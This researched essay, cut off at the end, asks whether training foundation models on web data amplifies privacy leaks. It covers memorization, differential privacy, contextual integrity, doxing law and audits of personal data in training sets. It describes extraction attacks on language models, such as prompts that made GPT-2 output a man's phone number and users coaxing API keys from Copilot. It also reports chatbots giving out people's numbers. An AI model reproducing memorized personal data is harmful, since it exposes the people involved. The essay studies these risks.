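# Whether Training on Web Data Amplifies Privacy Leaks Through Applications Built on Foundation Models

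## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and that many others then adapt to their own uses, such as chatbots, coding assistants and keyboards that suggest the next word. Much of that data comes from the web, which includes phone numbers, addresses, photographs and conversations that people posted for one purpose or by mistake, or that someone else posted. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022, revised 2024) argues that foundation models can amplify these leaks by carrying the details into new applications. The obvious objection is that whoever published the details caused the leak, and that a model later trained on them adds little.

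Much of the argument rests on the case of one man, whom the researchers call Peter W. to protect his identity. Given a snippet of web text beginning "East Stroudsburg Stroudsburg", GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, returned his full name, phone number, email address and physical address, as Carlini (2020) describes in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*. It also returned his fax number, and every item was accurate. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) found the case in an experiment they report in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, and they got the man's permission to use it before publishing. Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, searched the web for his details and found them on only six pages, all of them professional.

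Accounts differ on why Peter W. put the details online. Carlini and colleagues describe them as contact information for a software project, while Tramèr and colleagues say he posted them beside technical documents in a report to the government. In both accounts, he meant them for people with a professional reason to contact him. It is unclear how far the case generalizes. Wallace and colleagues answer the question in their title, "Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?", with "Most likely not", and GPT-2, at 1.5 billion parameters, is tiny by present standards. But the case does show that a model can memorize personal details that appear on only a handful of pages.

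### From a web page to a product

Developers first collect web data by scraping, in which a program follows links and copies the pages it reaches. To build GPT-2's training set, OpenAI followed links that users had posted on Reddit, stripped the formatting code from the pages, removed duplicate documents and kept about 40 gigabytes of text. Later datasets run to terabytes. Tramèr and colleagues point out that at this scale, much of the content inevitably has uncertain origins and is collected without explicit consent.

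Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model assign a probability to each possible next token given the ones before it. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behavior, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, for a document of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training lowers the loss

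L = − Σ log f(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where f is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Carlini and colleagues observe that the perfect solution to this task would be to remember, for every passage in the training set, exactly what followed. With so much text the model mostly learns general patterns instead. Carlini's illustration is the phrase "Mary had a little", which a language model will confidently continue with "lamb"; but if one training document had repeated "Mary had a little wombat" many times, the model might say "wombat". A phone number is all wombat. No general pattern of English predicts its digits, so the only way to lower the loss on them is to retain them.

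Memorization here means a model's retention of specific training content that it can later reproduce, and extraction means getting the model to output that content. Carlini and colleagues give a testable definition, under which a string s is extractable if some opening text c makes s the model's most likely continuation among all strings of the same length. If s also appears in at most k of the training documents, they call it "k-eidetic" memorized, after the word for photographic memory. Memorization is more worrying when k is smaller. A model that has retained the spelling of a common word has seen it in millions of documents, while Peter W.'s number was in a few. Membership inference is a weaker test that checks only whether a given record was in the training data, without recovering its content.

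A model can leak training data without storing it as a readable file. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, expressly avoids saying that a model "contains" a copy of its training data, and says only that it can generate such data in certain cases. A person whose number appears in the output is exposed either way. Training data can also appear without an attacker trying to extract it. Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorized training example among the 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published to demonstrate GPT-3, GPT-2's successor.

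Few companies pretrain their own model. Most fine-tune an existing one, which means they continue training it on a smaller dataset for a particular use. A product or service that runs on the resulting model is called a downstream application. Its makers may never have seen the web pages used to pretrain the model, and its users are even less likely to have seen them.

### What differential privacy covers

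Tramèr and colleagues were criticizing a common practice in privacy research, not web training in general. The practice is to pretrain a model on public web data with no protection, fine-tune it on private data with differential privacy, and call the finished model private.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a training procedure produces. Suppose that a procedure A, which includes some randomness, turns a dataset into a model. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighboring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

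Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighboring datasets are identical except for one record. A small ε (epsilon) makes the two probabilities nearly equal, so someone inspecting the model cannot tell with much confidence whether the record was included. A small δ (delta) allows for rare failures. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) puts the usual range of ε in language applications at 0.5 to 8, and the usual δ at roughly one divided by the number of records. The guarantee is much weaker at the top of that range because, setting δ aside, the probabilities can differ by a factor of up to e^ε, which is about 1.6 when ε is 0.5 and nearly 3,000 when ε is 8.

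The developer also has to decide what counts as a record. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (2018) explains that the definition can protect a single training example or everything that one user contributed. Protecting a user's whole contribution is the stronger guarantee, because protection for individual messages weakens when a user mentions the same secret in ten of them. The most popular training method, described in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021), limits how much any one example can change the weights at each step, then adds random noise to mask the example's remaining influence.

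The noise greatly reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, Tramèr and colleagues report that the best differentially private model without pretraining classified about 39% of images correctly at ε = 8, compared with at least 86.7% for ordinary training. Researchers reached 86.8% at the much stricter ε = 1 by starting from a model trained on 4 billion web images without privacy protection. This approach has caught on, and it seems sensible to learn grammar, which isn't private, from public text and apply the protection only to sensitive data. *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training* (2020) tried this early on, and *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) reports differentially private fine-tuning on users' data for a real product, the SwiftKey keyboard.

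Tramèr and colleagues show what the recipe leaves out by imagining a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' private chat messages. The company applies differential privacy with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹², far stricter than usual, and promises users that the model preserves their privacy. Peter W. then types the beginning of a sentence about his own phone number, and the model fills in the number, followed by his fax number and addresses. When he complains, the company answers that its guarantee is intact and that he compromised his own privacy years ago, when he posted the number.

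The company is right about the mathematics. In the inequality above, D is the collection of chat messages. The pretrained weights are part of A, so they are the same on both sides. Let S be the set of finished models that complete Peter W.'s number. If GPT-2 already completes it and fine-tuning leaves that ability alone, the probability of ending up in S is close to 1 whichever messages the company includes. The inequality holds, because 1 is less than e^0.1, or about 1.105, but it does not protect his number. Suppose instead that a user typed a password in one chat and nowhere else, and that training without her record has a one-in-a-million chance of yielding a model that completes it. With her record, the chance is at most about 1.105 in a million, so the guarantee does protect her password.

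The company and the conversation are fictional. GPT-2 did reproduce the number, but the prompt that Carlini published was the snippet of web text, not a question about the man by name.

The company's defense has a respected precedent in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014), which considers a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. The book does not count this as a leak of his information, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him. Likewise, the model would produce Peter W.'s number with or without his chat messages. But the smoker was harmed by a fact about smokers in general, while Peter W. was harmed by a record about himself. That record was in a dataset the guarantee did not cover, and the model could hardly have produced the number without it.

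Other researchers have largely accepted this part of the critique. In *Advancing Differential Privacy*, Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2024) define public data as data free of privacy constraints and accept that it may be scraped, but warn that some online data was posted illegally, without the owner's knowledge, or for one context only. Kamath is an author of both this paper and the critique, so the agreement is less independent than it looks. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) calls the assumption that pretraining data is harmless more dubious the more that data resembles the private data.

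If the same records appear in both stages, the protection in the second stage comes too late. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) makes the guarantee conditional on there being no such overlap, and its experiments use only Wikipedia articles created after 2020 so that none can have been in the training data of the pretrained model, GPT-J 6B. A company cannot so easily check whether its customer messages were in a model's pretraining data. *SynBench* (2025), a test suite for differentially private text generation, checks nominally private datasets for exact matches with a public web corpus. It uses that corpus as a stand-in because the developer of the LLaMA models has not released their recent training data.

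Developers can also protect the pretraining data if they accept a weaker model. Sinha and colleagues pretrained VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, under differential privacy at ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. They then gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of its training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorization, exact or approximate, whereas every earlier Gemma model without this protection showed some. VaultGemma scored about 11 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while an unprotected Google model of the same size scored about 40. Sinha and colleagues compare its overall usefulness to that of unprotected models from roughly five years earlier.

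Even this guarantee covers individual sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than people, and two copies of the same sequence count as two units. Six pages with Peter W.'s number would make at least six units, so the formal protection for him is weaker than for any one page. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2021. To protect a person properly, a developer would have to combine every page that mentions him into one record, and they saw no clear way to do that at the scale of the web, where one page may describe many people.

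Tramèr and colleagues object to the label "private", but they do not claim that differential privacy fails to provide the guarantee it defines. People who see a "private" model reveal their details may stop trusting differential privacy even where an agency applies it to all the data, as with the US census. NIST, the US standards agency, has since issued guidelines for evaluating differential privacy claims, such as a vendor's assurance that nobody can be re-identified from a database.

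### Publication or training

The complaint so far concerns what companies may call private. Tramèr and colleagues make the broader claim, about amplification, in reply to an objection they raise themselves, that the original publication leaked the data and training did not. They reject this objection because models "have the capacity to amplify this leakage" by spreading the information in a much broader context, for example through new applications built on the pretrained model. They compare this to doxing, in which someone republishes a person's scattered details in one easily found place.

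Wallace and colleagues had made a similar point using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the context it came from. They note that a search engine also copies personal data from the web but shows it only as search results. A customer-service chatbot built on GPT-2 has no record of why Peter W. posted his number and might output it inadvertently.

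The objection is most plausible when people publish their own details, but some of the examples that Tramèr and colleagues give are not like that. GPT-2's training set included a transcript of an online chat, several thousand messages long, on sensitive political and social topics. The participants probably did not know they were being recorded. In another case, a programmer reportedly uploaded the key to a cryptocurrency wallet to a public code repository by accident; the coding assistant Copilot memorized the key, and another user withdrew the money. That would be a concrete loss through a finished product, but Tramèr and colleagues took the case from a news report and did not investigate it themselves. In both cases, someone other than the model's developer made the data public first. The victims deserve less blame than people who deliberately publish their own details, but the objection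 does not really depend on blame.

In a footnote, Tramèr and colleagues call it a "(subjective) *moral* argument" that the trainer of a model bears some culpability for passing the information on, and they leave legal liability aside. They do not measure amplification. Their claim about "capacity" is also easy to satisfy, since one product that gave a stranger one phone number would be enough. Whether models add much exposure in practice is an empirical question. Carlini and colleagues provide some evidence against added exposure, because GPT-2 was trained on public pages and web searches could turn up the text they extracted.

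Amplification is the exposure of personal data that a model adds to a baseline, which is the exposure that the original publication and ordinary web search would have caused anyway. Anyone who searched for Peter W. could find his six pages before GPT-2 existed. The model amplified the leak only to the extent that people got his number from it, or from something built on it, and would not otherwise have come across it. Tramèr and colleagues do not estimate how many such people there are.

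Judging the claim requires answering several separate questions. The first is whether repeating public information is a harm at all. If it isn't, the moral argument fails even if a model repeatedly gives out Peter W.'s phone number. The second is what enters the training set, since developers filter out some personal data. The third is how much of the remaining data a model memorizes, and what determines whether it retains one phone number and not another.

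The later steps are just as uncertain. Carlini and colleagues thought that fine-tuning might make a model "forget" some of what it had memorized, and left it to future work to find out what passes to derived models. It is also unclear what finished products emit once their makers have added filters and trained them to refuse certain requests. Some products also search the live web, so a phone number they display may not come from training. Nor is it clear whether anyone can withdraw a detail afterwards. Peter W. could ask the owners of six websites to delete his details, but that would not remove them from weights that others have already downloaded. All of this affects how much exposure a model adds for a person whose details could already be found with a search, which also remains uncertain.

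## Whether repeating public information is a further privacy harm

Anyone who says that a model amplifies a leak assumes that repeating public information can do further harm. Tramèr and colleagues defend this assumption briefly, relying on three premises. The first is that information can be open to everyone and still be hard to find. The second is that spreading it to a new audience, or for a new purpose, can break the terms on which someone shared it. The third is that whoever spreads it bears some responsibility, even if someone else published it first. If all three are true, a developer whose model gives out a stranger's phone number shares the blame. But each premise can fail separately. If the number was never hard to find, the model does not expose the person further. If giving it to a new audience breaks no terms, the person is more exposed but not wronged. If only the original publisher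 is responsible, the person is wronged, but not by the developer.

### Public but hard to find

American lawyers use the term "practical obscurity" for information that is public but hard to find. The phrase became prominent through a dispute over the FBI's "rap sheet" on Charles Medico, a list of any arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. A CBS News correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had asked the FBI for it. A state commission had reported that organized crime figures dominated the Medico family's company, which had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the files of three of Medico's relatives after they died but refused to release his. The requesters sued in 1979, and the case reached the Supreme Court ten years later.

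The requesters wanted only the parts of Medico's rap sheet that were already public record, since courts usually document arrests and convictions in open files. An appeals court agreed that Medico's privacy interest in such facts was minimal at best. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice John Paul Stevens saw a "vast difference" between records found by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerized summary in one place. He reasoned that nobody would need a lawsuit to get a summary if it were freely available, and that a compilation can affect privacy more than its separate pieces do. Forty-seven states already restricted access to such summaries, although the events in them were public. Department of Justice guidance restates the result as a categorical rule, so agencies can withhold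 rap sheets without weighing each request.

The decision interprets one exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which governs what federal agencies must release. Stevens noted that whether a person can sue for invasion of privacy is a separate question, and that someone who takes a fact from the public record may be free to publish it. The case supports the view that the effort needed to find information matters to privacy, but it doesn't set a rule for companies that copy the web.

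Finding things also takes much less effort than it did in 1989. Peter W.'s six pages were not obscure in Stevens's sense, because a web search turned them up, but other information still is. Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, describes asking several chatbots for his own number. ChatGPT returned one he had used for many years and since given up, along with his old address. Both apparently came from a PDF of a records request he had sent to a federal agency in 2016. Few people would have opened that file to find out where he lived. ChatGPT may have found it through a live web search, so the episode is weak evidence about training, but it shows that a document can be on the open web and remain practically obscure.

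Tramèr and colleagues give the example of surveillance cameras. Many have so little security that anyone can watch the footage online, although the people filmed expect only security staff to see it. The researchers also worry about models that link data, since someone could use an image model trained on the whole internet to match a photograph posted anonymously with one that carries a name. The person in the photograph would lose the protection of being hard to identify, even though no new fact had appeared online.

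### The terms on which people share

Losing obscurity is not always a wrong. A restaurant owner will probably be pleased if their phone number becomes easier to find. Privacy researchers often use contextual integrity to separate the welcome cases from the others. Nissenbaum introduced this theory of privacy norms to legal scholarship in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, a textbook discussion of research ethics, notes that many people would not mind their doctor sharing their health records with another doctor but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. The records are the same in both cases, so labeling them "private" or "public" cannot explain why people object to only one.

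The theory describes any flow of information by five parameters: the data subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the information type (such as a diagnosis or an address), and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information moves, such as confidentiality or consent). Suppose a programmer puts her phone number on a software project's page so users can report problems, and a chatbot later returns the number to someone who asks for it.

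| Parameter | On the project page | In a chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The programmer | The programmer |
| Sender | The programmer | The company that runs the chatbot |
| Recipient | Visitors to the page, mostly users of the software | Anyone who asks |
| Information type | A contact number for the project | A person's phone number, with no sign of what it was for |
| Transmission principle | Call about the software | No condition |

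The second flow shares only its data subject with the first, which makes it suspect but does not settle whether it is wrong. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis describes the usual test in two steps. An analyst first compares the flow with the norms of its setting or, if the technology is new, with those of the most similar older setting. If the flow departs from those norms, the analyst then asks whether it still serves the purposes of the setting or wider moral and political values. Someone who has found a security hole in the software and needs to reach the programmer tonight is using her number as she intended, while an angry former partner is not. The company that runs the chatbot usually cannot tell them apart, yet on this test it has done wrong only when it gives the number to the former partner.

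In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), Brown, Lee and colleagues object to the training as well as to particular answers. (Tramèr is a co-author, so the two papers are not independent.) They argue that to preserve privacy, a model must reveal private information only in the right contexts and to the right people. For example, a developer may post contact details on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where anyone can see them, but for a well-defined purpose. They conclude that publicly accessible text is not necessarily "public-intended".

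Their main reason is that text alone often does not show who was meant to see it. They imagine Alice texting Bob about her divorce, and Bob then texting Charlie about it. If a developer deletes everything Alice wrote, Bob's reply asking about custody of her children still reveals the divorce. If the developer deletes that whole conversation, Bob's message to Charlie remains. The number of people who know a secret is not a reliable guide either. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, leaked documents about shell companies, for a year before publishing, and the material was sensitive throughout. People handle secrets by remembering them and judging whom to tell. A general-purpose language model serves everyone, so it has no suitable audience for text meant for only some people.

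Asking writers for permission would not solve the problem, because people write about each other. Brown and colleagues found that an employee of Enron, the energy company, had emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. A developer who asked only him for consent to use the email would not have had hers. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that its authors explicitly meant for the public.

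Part of their case is now out of date. They argued that language models could not judge context, and cited studies in which chatbots responded badly to users who mentioned suicide or harassment. When Novak tried five chatbots in 2026, four refused to give his phone number. Gemini instead offered email addresses that he had published himself. The chatbots' judgments were still crude. Grok refused even though it identified the request as being for his own number, and Perplexity withheld the number but gave his username on Signal, a messaging app.

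Contextual integrity also may not give definite answers, because, as Diamantis points out, the result depends on which older setting the analyst chooses for comparison. Supporters of the theory have compared search engines to public libraries, where readers expect confidentiality, but Google could just as well describe its users as customers. The same dispute arises with chatbots. Giving out the programmer's number is normal if a chatbot resembles a directory-assistance operator, who reads out numbers to any caller, but it is a breach if the chatbot resembles a colleague who passes on a number he got for work. The theory's second step adds freedom, security, efficiency and other values without ranking them. Diamantis expects well-funded companies to win such arguments in court and the practices they defend to become new norms. After ten years of chatbots giving out phone numbers, people might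 no longer have an expectation of privacy to appeal to.

Diamantis criticizes the theory as a legal rule, and he concedes that every alternative may be worse. The argument about models depends only on the weaker claim that some terms of sharing still apply after publication. That claim is hard to deny for the private chat that ended up in GPT-2's training data, but it is much more debatable for a programmer who posts her own number where anyone can read it.

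### How far the doxing analogy goes

Tramèr and colleagues take their account of doxing from Douglas's philosophical analysis, *Doxing* (2016). One of his examples is the Nuremberg Files, a website that began in 1997 and listed the names and personal details of American doctors who performed abortions, as well as details about their families. Some of this information, such as the addresses of clinics, would have been public anyway. The site's creators turned publishing it into doxing by presenting it in a way that encouraged harassment.

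Douglas distinguishes three kinds of doxing: removing a person's anonymity, revealing where to find them, and discrediting them with intimate material. He puts phone numbers in the first group because publishing one ties it to a legal name. Home addresses fall in the second, and he considers publishing them unjustifiable because doing so deliberately raises the risk of physical harm. A model that outputs someone's phone number and home address therefore releases the same information a doxer might.

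A chatbot's disclosure differs from doxing in most other respects. Douglas defines doxing as an intentional release by a third party, often to humiliate, threaten or punish, and *Doxing Ethics* (Naskali, Rantanen and colleagues, 2024) also makes intention part of the definition. A model developer usually does not know that a particular number is in the training data and has no interest in the person it belongs to. Doxing also puts details on the internet for everyone, whereas a chatbot gives them to one user at a time. Doxers rely on evidence that others can check, while a chatbot may give details of the wrong person. When Novak asked ChatGPT for another number in California, it returned one that belonged to a different Matt Novak.

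Still, people can be harmed without anyone intending it. Novak cites a report in *MIT Technology Review* about a software developer in Israel who started getting customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number. Douglas holds that the legitimacy of a disclosure depends on the foreseeable risk of harm as well as the motive, and that the person who discloses has to justify it. Developers have no malicious motive, but they have been able to foresee this kind of harm at least since Carlini and colleagues published Peter W.'s case in 2020. Their fault is better described as carelessness than as doxing. If a user deliberately gets a target's address from a chatbot and posts it, the user is the doxer, and the developer is at fault for making the doxing easier.

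### Responsibility after someone else has published

The closest legal precedent on responsibility is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014). In 1998 the newspaper *La Vanguardia* ran two notices that named Mario Costeja González and advertised a property auction to recover social security debts. Twelve years later a Google search for his name still led to the notices. He complained to Spain's data protection agency that the debt proceedings had ended years before. The agency let the newspaper keep the pages, because a ministry had ordered the notices to attract bidders, but it upheld his complaint against Google.

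A model developer could make the same defense that Google did. Google argued that it processed everything on the web without singling out personal data, and that it neither knew about nor controlled what others had published. The court rejected both arguments. It held that Google was processing personal data even though it treated all data alike, the data were already public, and Google had not altered them. Google was responsible for this processing because it decided the purposes and means. Publishers can ask search engines to skip a page, but Google was still responsible when they had not done so.

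The court's reason for treating the search engine separately from the newspaper resembles the idea of amplification. Search engines bring information to people "who otherwise would not have found the web page". A search for a name also collects scattered pages into a more or less detailed profile of the person. The court concluded that these effects could significantly affect people's privacy, beyond what publishers had done. It also held that a search company may have to remove a link even when the linked page is lawful.

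The judgment applies a data protection directive, so it concerns legal duties, not moral blame. How such duties apply to model developers is a separate question. The judgment also depends on people being able to search by name. A search engine reliably returns what is on the web about a person, while GPT-2 produced Peter W.'s details in response to a snippet of web text. The more reliably a model answers questions about named people, the better the court's reasoning fits it.

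### Objections and replies

Novak recalls that every American city once gave each household a book listing nearly everyone's phone number and address, and that people thought this extremely normal. If the phone book violated nobody's privacy, it is hard to see why a chatbot does so by returning one of the numbers. On this view, the harm comes from a recent change in attitudes, which could reverse.

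But phone companies distributed phone books locally, people knew that they were listed, and the entries contained little beyond a name, an address and a number. People who accepted that arrangement did not accept every later use of their number. An entry can also reveal much more today because, as Douglas observes, almost anyone with the time and desire can start from a name and compile a dossier. The objection does hold for some data. Brown and colleagues themselves consider a company's phone number harmless, and Peter W.'s details, which appeared only on professional pages, are closer to that than to a private citizen's unlisted number.

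Search engines already copy the web, index it by name and show the results to anyone, and most people accept them. A language model seems to do the same thing less reliably, which makes it harder to object to training. The CJEU's finding that search engines add harm of their own partly answers this objection. If models resemble search engines, that is a reason to hold the operators of both responsible. A search result also links to its source, where a reader can see that the number belongs to a software project, and the link stops working if the owner deletes the page. Brown and colleagues point out that a model trained on an earlier version acts as an archive of text that someone has since changed or removed. These differences matter most for pages that have disappeared or that readers could easily misunderstand. If the page is still online and appears at the top of a search for the person's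 name, the model adds little further harm.

Publishers and data brokers are also more direct causes of the harm, so it seems odd to blame the model's developer, the company furthest from the original disclosure. The publisher put the details online and can take them down. Data brokers collect and sell personal records, deliberately building the kind of compilation that worried Stevens. The developer copied an enormous number of pages without looking at this one, and may never learn that it contained a phone number.

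However, one party's responsibility does not necessarily reduce another's. The CJEU noted that even if publishers helped determine how search engines processed their pages, Google would be no less responsible. In Costeja González's case, the publisher had a legal justification, but Google was still answerable. In other cases there may be no publisher to approach, because the owner of an insecure camera does not know that it is streaming, or because nobody can trace whoever posted a private chat. Distance does affect how much blame a developer deserves. A company that never heard about a number deserves little, while one that hears from the person and keeps selling the same model unchanged deserves more. It is easier to defend the claim that the developer bears some of the blame than to defend any particular share, but developers can learn little from that claim about what they should do.

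A general rule against repeating public facts would burden journalists, biographers and historians. The reporters in the Medico case, for example, were investigating a man whose company had allegedly profited from a corrupt congressman. Stevens accepted that the public had some interest in the man's record, but ruled that the Freedom of Information Act exists to expose the conduct of the government, not of private citizens. In a separate opinion, Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but objected to a blanket rule. He asked what would happen if a rap sheet showed that a candidate for Congress had committed tax fraud five years earlier. A general rule would also limit the data available to AI researchers. Tramèr and colleagues concede that the value of pretraining seems to come mostly from massive, uncurated datasets, and developers would have to give up much of that text if they used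 only what people had explicitly meant for the public.

The argument about amplification does not require such a rule, because a real harm can still be worth causing. Douglas accepts some disclosures that expose wrongdoing, provided they reveal no more than necessary. The European directive behind the CJEU ruling allows exemptions for journalism and lets researchers reuse data under safeguards. A reporter who publishes a candidate's conviction has chosen that fact and can defend the choice. When a customer service chatbot outputs a stranger's phone number, nobody chose to publish it, and the customer learns nothing worth knowing. The burden on speech and research also depends on where a restriction applies. Removing all text of uncertain purpose from training sets would be a heavy burden. Stopping a finished product from giving out private phone numbers is a much lighter one, and four of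 the five chatbots Novak tested already withheld his.

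## What personal data web training sets contain

Personal data can be harder or easier to remove from training sets depending on its source and form. Much of it comes through Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. As of 2026, Common Crawl says its archive holds more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes), and it adds more than two billion pages about once a month.

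*Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) describes how Common Crawl chooses pages, drawing on interviews with its director and main crawl engineer. The crawler starts from a database of known addresses, which held about 25 billion in August 2023. Each website gets a score that rises with the number of sites linking to it, directly or through others, and the crawler copies more pages from sites with high scores. It keeps a page's code and text but usually leaves out the images. Crawlers can't see what is behind a login, but they can collect blogs, personal web pages and public LinkedIn profiles, according to Scientific American. A phone number on a large site with many links to it is therefore more likely to end up in the archive than one on a homepage with few.

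Common Crawl deliberately curates very little. Its director told Baack that a page it removed might be useful to somebody, such as a researcher measuring hate speech. The developers who build training sets do the filtering. According to Baack, the popular filtered versions rely on simple techniques, often aimed at pornography and at leftover page elements such as menu text. A clean, well-written page that includes somebody's home address easily passes these filters.

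### Who put the data there

A filtering program has access to the text of a page but not to who posted it or why. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish data that people shared on purpose for a particular use, like Peter W.'s phone number, from data that someone posted by mistake or without the person's knowledge. The chat log in GPT-2's training set shows how easily unintended data gets in. Somebody published the transcript from IRC, an old text chat system, and a Reddit user linked to it. OpenAI treated such links as a sign that a page was worth including, so a private conversation can end up in the training set because it is indiscreet.

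Little evidence supports the report that Copilot gave away the cryptocurrency key. Tramèr and colleagues relied on a single article, which the technology news site *The Register* published on May 3, 2022. Their account gives no name, date or amount, and no way to rule out that the thief read the key directly in the public repository.

*GitHub Copilot and API Keys* (2021), a blog post from July of that year, describes two similar, earlier reports about API keys, the passwords that programs use to access a service. An engineer at the email company SendGrid reportedly asked Copilot for keys and got working ones. The developer Linus Groh got an Airbnb web address containing a key that worked, and that stopped working when he changed it. Groh's test is decent evidence that Copilot had reproduced a real key, because an invented one would almost never work. He could not tell where it came from,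 and wondered whether Airbnb had leaked it, GitHub had trained on private code, or the key was meant to be public. It is therefore plausible that a coding assistant could give away the key to a wallet, but the only evidence that one did, and that a theft followed, is one press report.

### The CommonPool audit

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, searched for personal data in DataComp CommonPool, a public training set of 12.8 billion images with captions. The dataset's makers took the addresses and descriptions of images from Common Crawl snapshots dating from 2014 to 2022, downloaded the images, and discarded those that a program marked as sexual or toxic. In April 2023 they released a table of links and captions, along with a script that downloads the images from the original websites. They warned that the dataset very probably contained sensitive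 data. The script blurs every face that a detection program has marked, unless the user turns blurring off.

In April 2025 Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million samples, with the default settings. Programs that look for identity numbers also flag random strings of digits, so the researchers used them only to find candidates and then inspected the images themselves. They confirmed that the sample included credit cards with full names and security codes, US driver's licenses and social security numbers, passports from various countries, and birth certificates (mostly of celebrities). They give no total for these documents, so the audit doesn't show how common they are in the dataset.

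The researchers counted job applications. They used text-recognition software to extract the words in each image, then searched for terms such as "resume" and "cover letter", which returned 3,770 samples. They could still download 3,634 of the images. After they discarded those that were illegible, obviously fake or not résumés, 805 remained. To confirm that a document described a real person, they looked for a LinkedIn profile, news story or similar page with the same name and at least three matching details, such as a job title, city or graduation year. They found one for 168 of the documents.

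Since the sample is a thousandth of the dataset, 168 documents correspond to about 168,000 in the whole. Allowing for sampling error, Hong and colleagues estimate between 136,000 and 200,000. The true number is probably higher, because real applicants with no public profile fail the test and a search of the captions produced about 14,000 further possible matches, too many to check by hand.

Requiring a public profile also selects people whose careers were already on the web, but their résumés often disclosed much more than people put on LinkedIn. Of the 168 résumés, 112 included a physical address, and some listed a disability, a criminal record or a passport number. Others exposed information about people other than the applicant, including references, one applicant's father and children whose birth dates a parent had listed.

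Photographs can also reveal personal data by accident, because many cameras store the location and sometimes the owner's name in the image file. Hong and colleagues examined 5,000 images with location tags and found precise coordinates in 28.6% of them. About 6% of those also contained a full name.

To test the face blurring, the researchers ran Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face detector, on 100,000 random images. It detected faces in 1,445 images where CommonPool's own detector had found none. The researchers checked these by eye and found real human faces in 854, while the rest showed drawings or nothing resembling a face. That is 0.854% of the sample, which scales to about 109 million images across the dataset, with a published range of 100 to 119 million.

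The tool had marked faces in about 25,000 of the same 100,000 images, so it missed only a few percent of the images that contained any. The total it missed is enormous because the dataset is so large. Most of the missed faces were also very small, under 400 square pixels (20 by 20), which makes them hard to recognize. The captions are a bigger gap because blurring doesn't change them. Among the 12.8 million samples, the researchers found 142 that linked a full name to the person's religion, race, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Many of these people were celebrities, but one was a high school student at a queer event, who had given the photograph to a news site for an interview.

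### Email addresses and phone numbers in text

The best-known counts of personal data in text collections come from *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar et al., 2023), which searched ten collections used to train models. It used regular expressions, which find strings that fit a pattern, such as the characters, @ sign and domain name that make up an email address. It then estimated the total for each collection from the share of real matches in samples of 100 checked by hand. The table gives the results for six of the ten. OpenWebText is an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training set, C4 and mC4-en are versions of Common Crawl that Google filtered, The Pile and RedPajama mix web pages with other sources, and LAION-2B-en consists of image captions.

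| Collection | Email addresses | Matches that were real | Phone numbers | Matches that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 364,000 | 99% | 533,000 | 87% |
| C4 | 7.6 million | 99% | 19.7 million | 92% |
| The Pile | 19.8 million | 43% | 38 million | 65% |
| RedPajama | 35.2 million | 100% | 70.2 million | 94% |
| mC4-en | 201 million | 92% | 4 billion | 66% |
| LAION-2B-en | 636,000 | 94% | 1 million | 7% |

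These figures count strings rather than people. Four billion phone numbers is far more than the number of English speakers, so the figure for mC4-en must include many repeats and business lines. Some of the numbers in C4 come from a reverse phone lookup site that generated a near-identical page for each one. A model that learns a pizzeria's number harms nobody, but the counts don't separate business numbers from private ones. Filtering at this scale would have to be very accurate, because removing 99.9% of the phone numbers in mC4-en would still leave four million.

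Hong and colleagues provide more recent figures that cover more kinds of personal data, but only in images and their captions. In the 12.8 million CommonPool samples, Microsoft's Presidio tool flagged about 1.3 million names, 370,000 addresses and 16,000 email addresses in the captions, and another 3.3 million names in text inside the images. The researchers warn that many of these flags were wrong.

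### One page, many models

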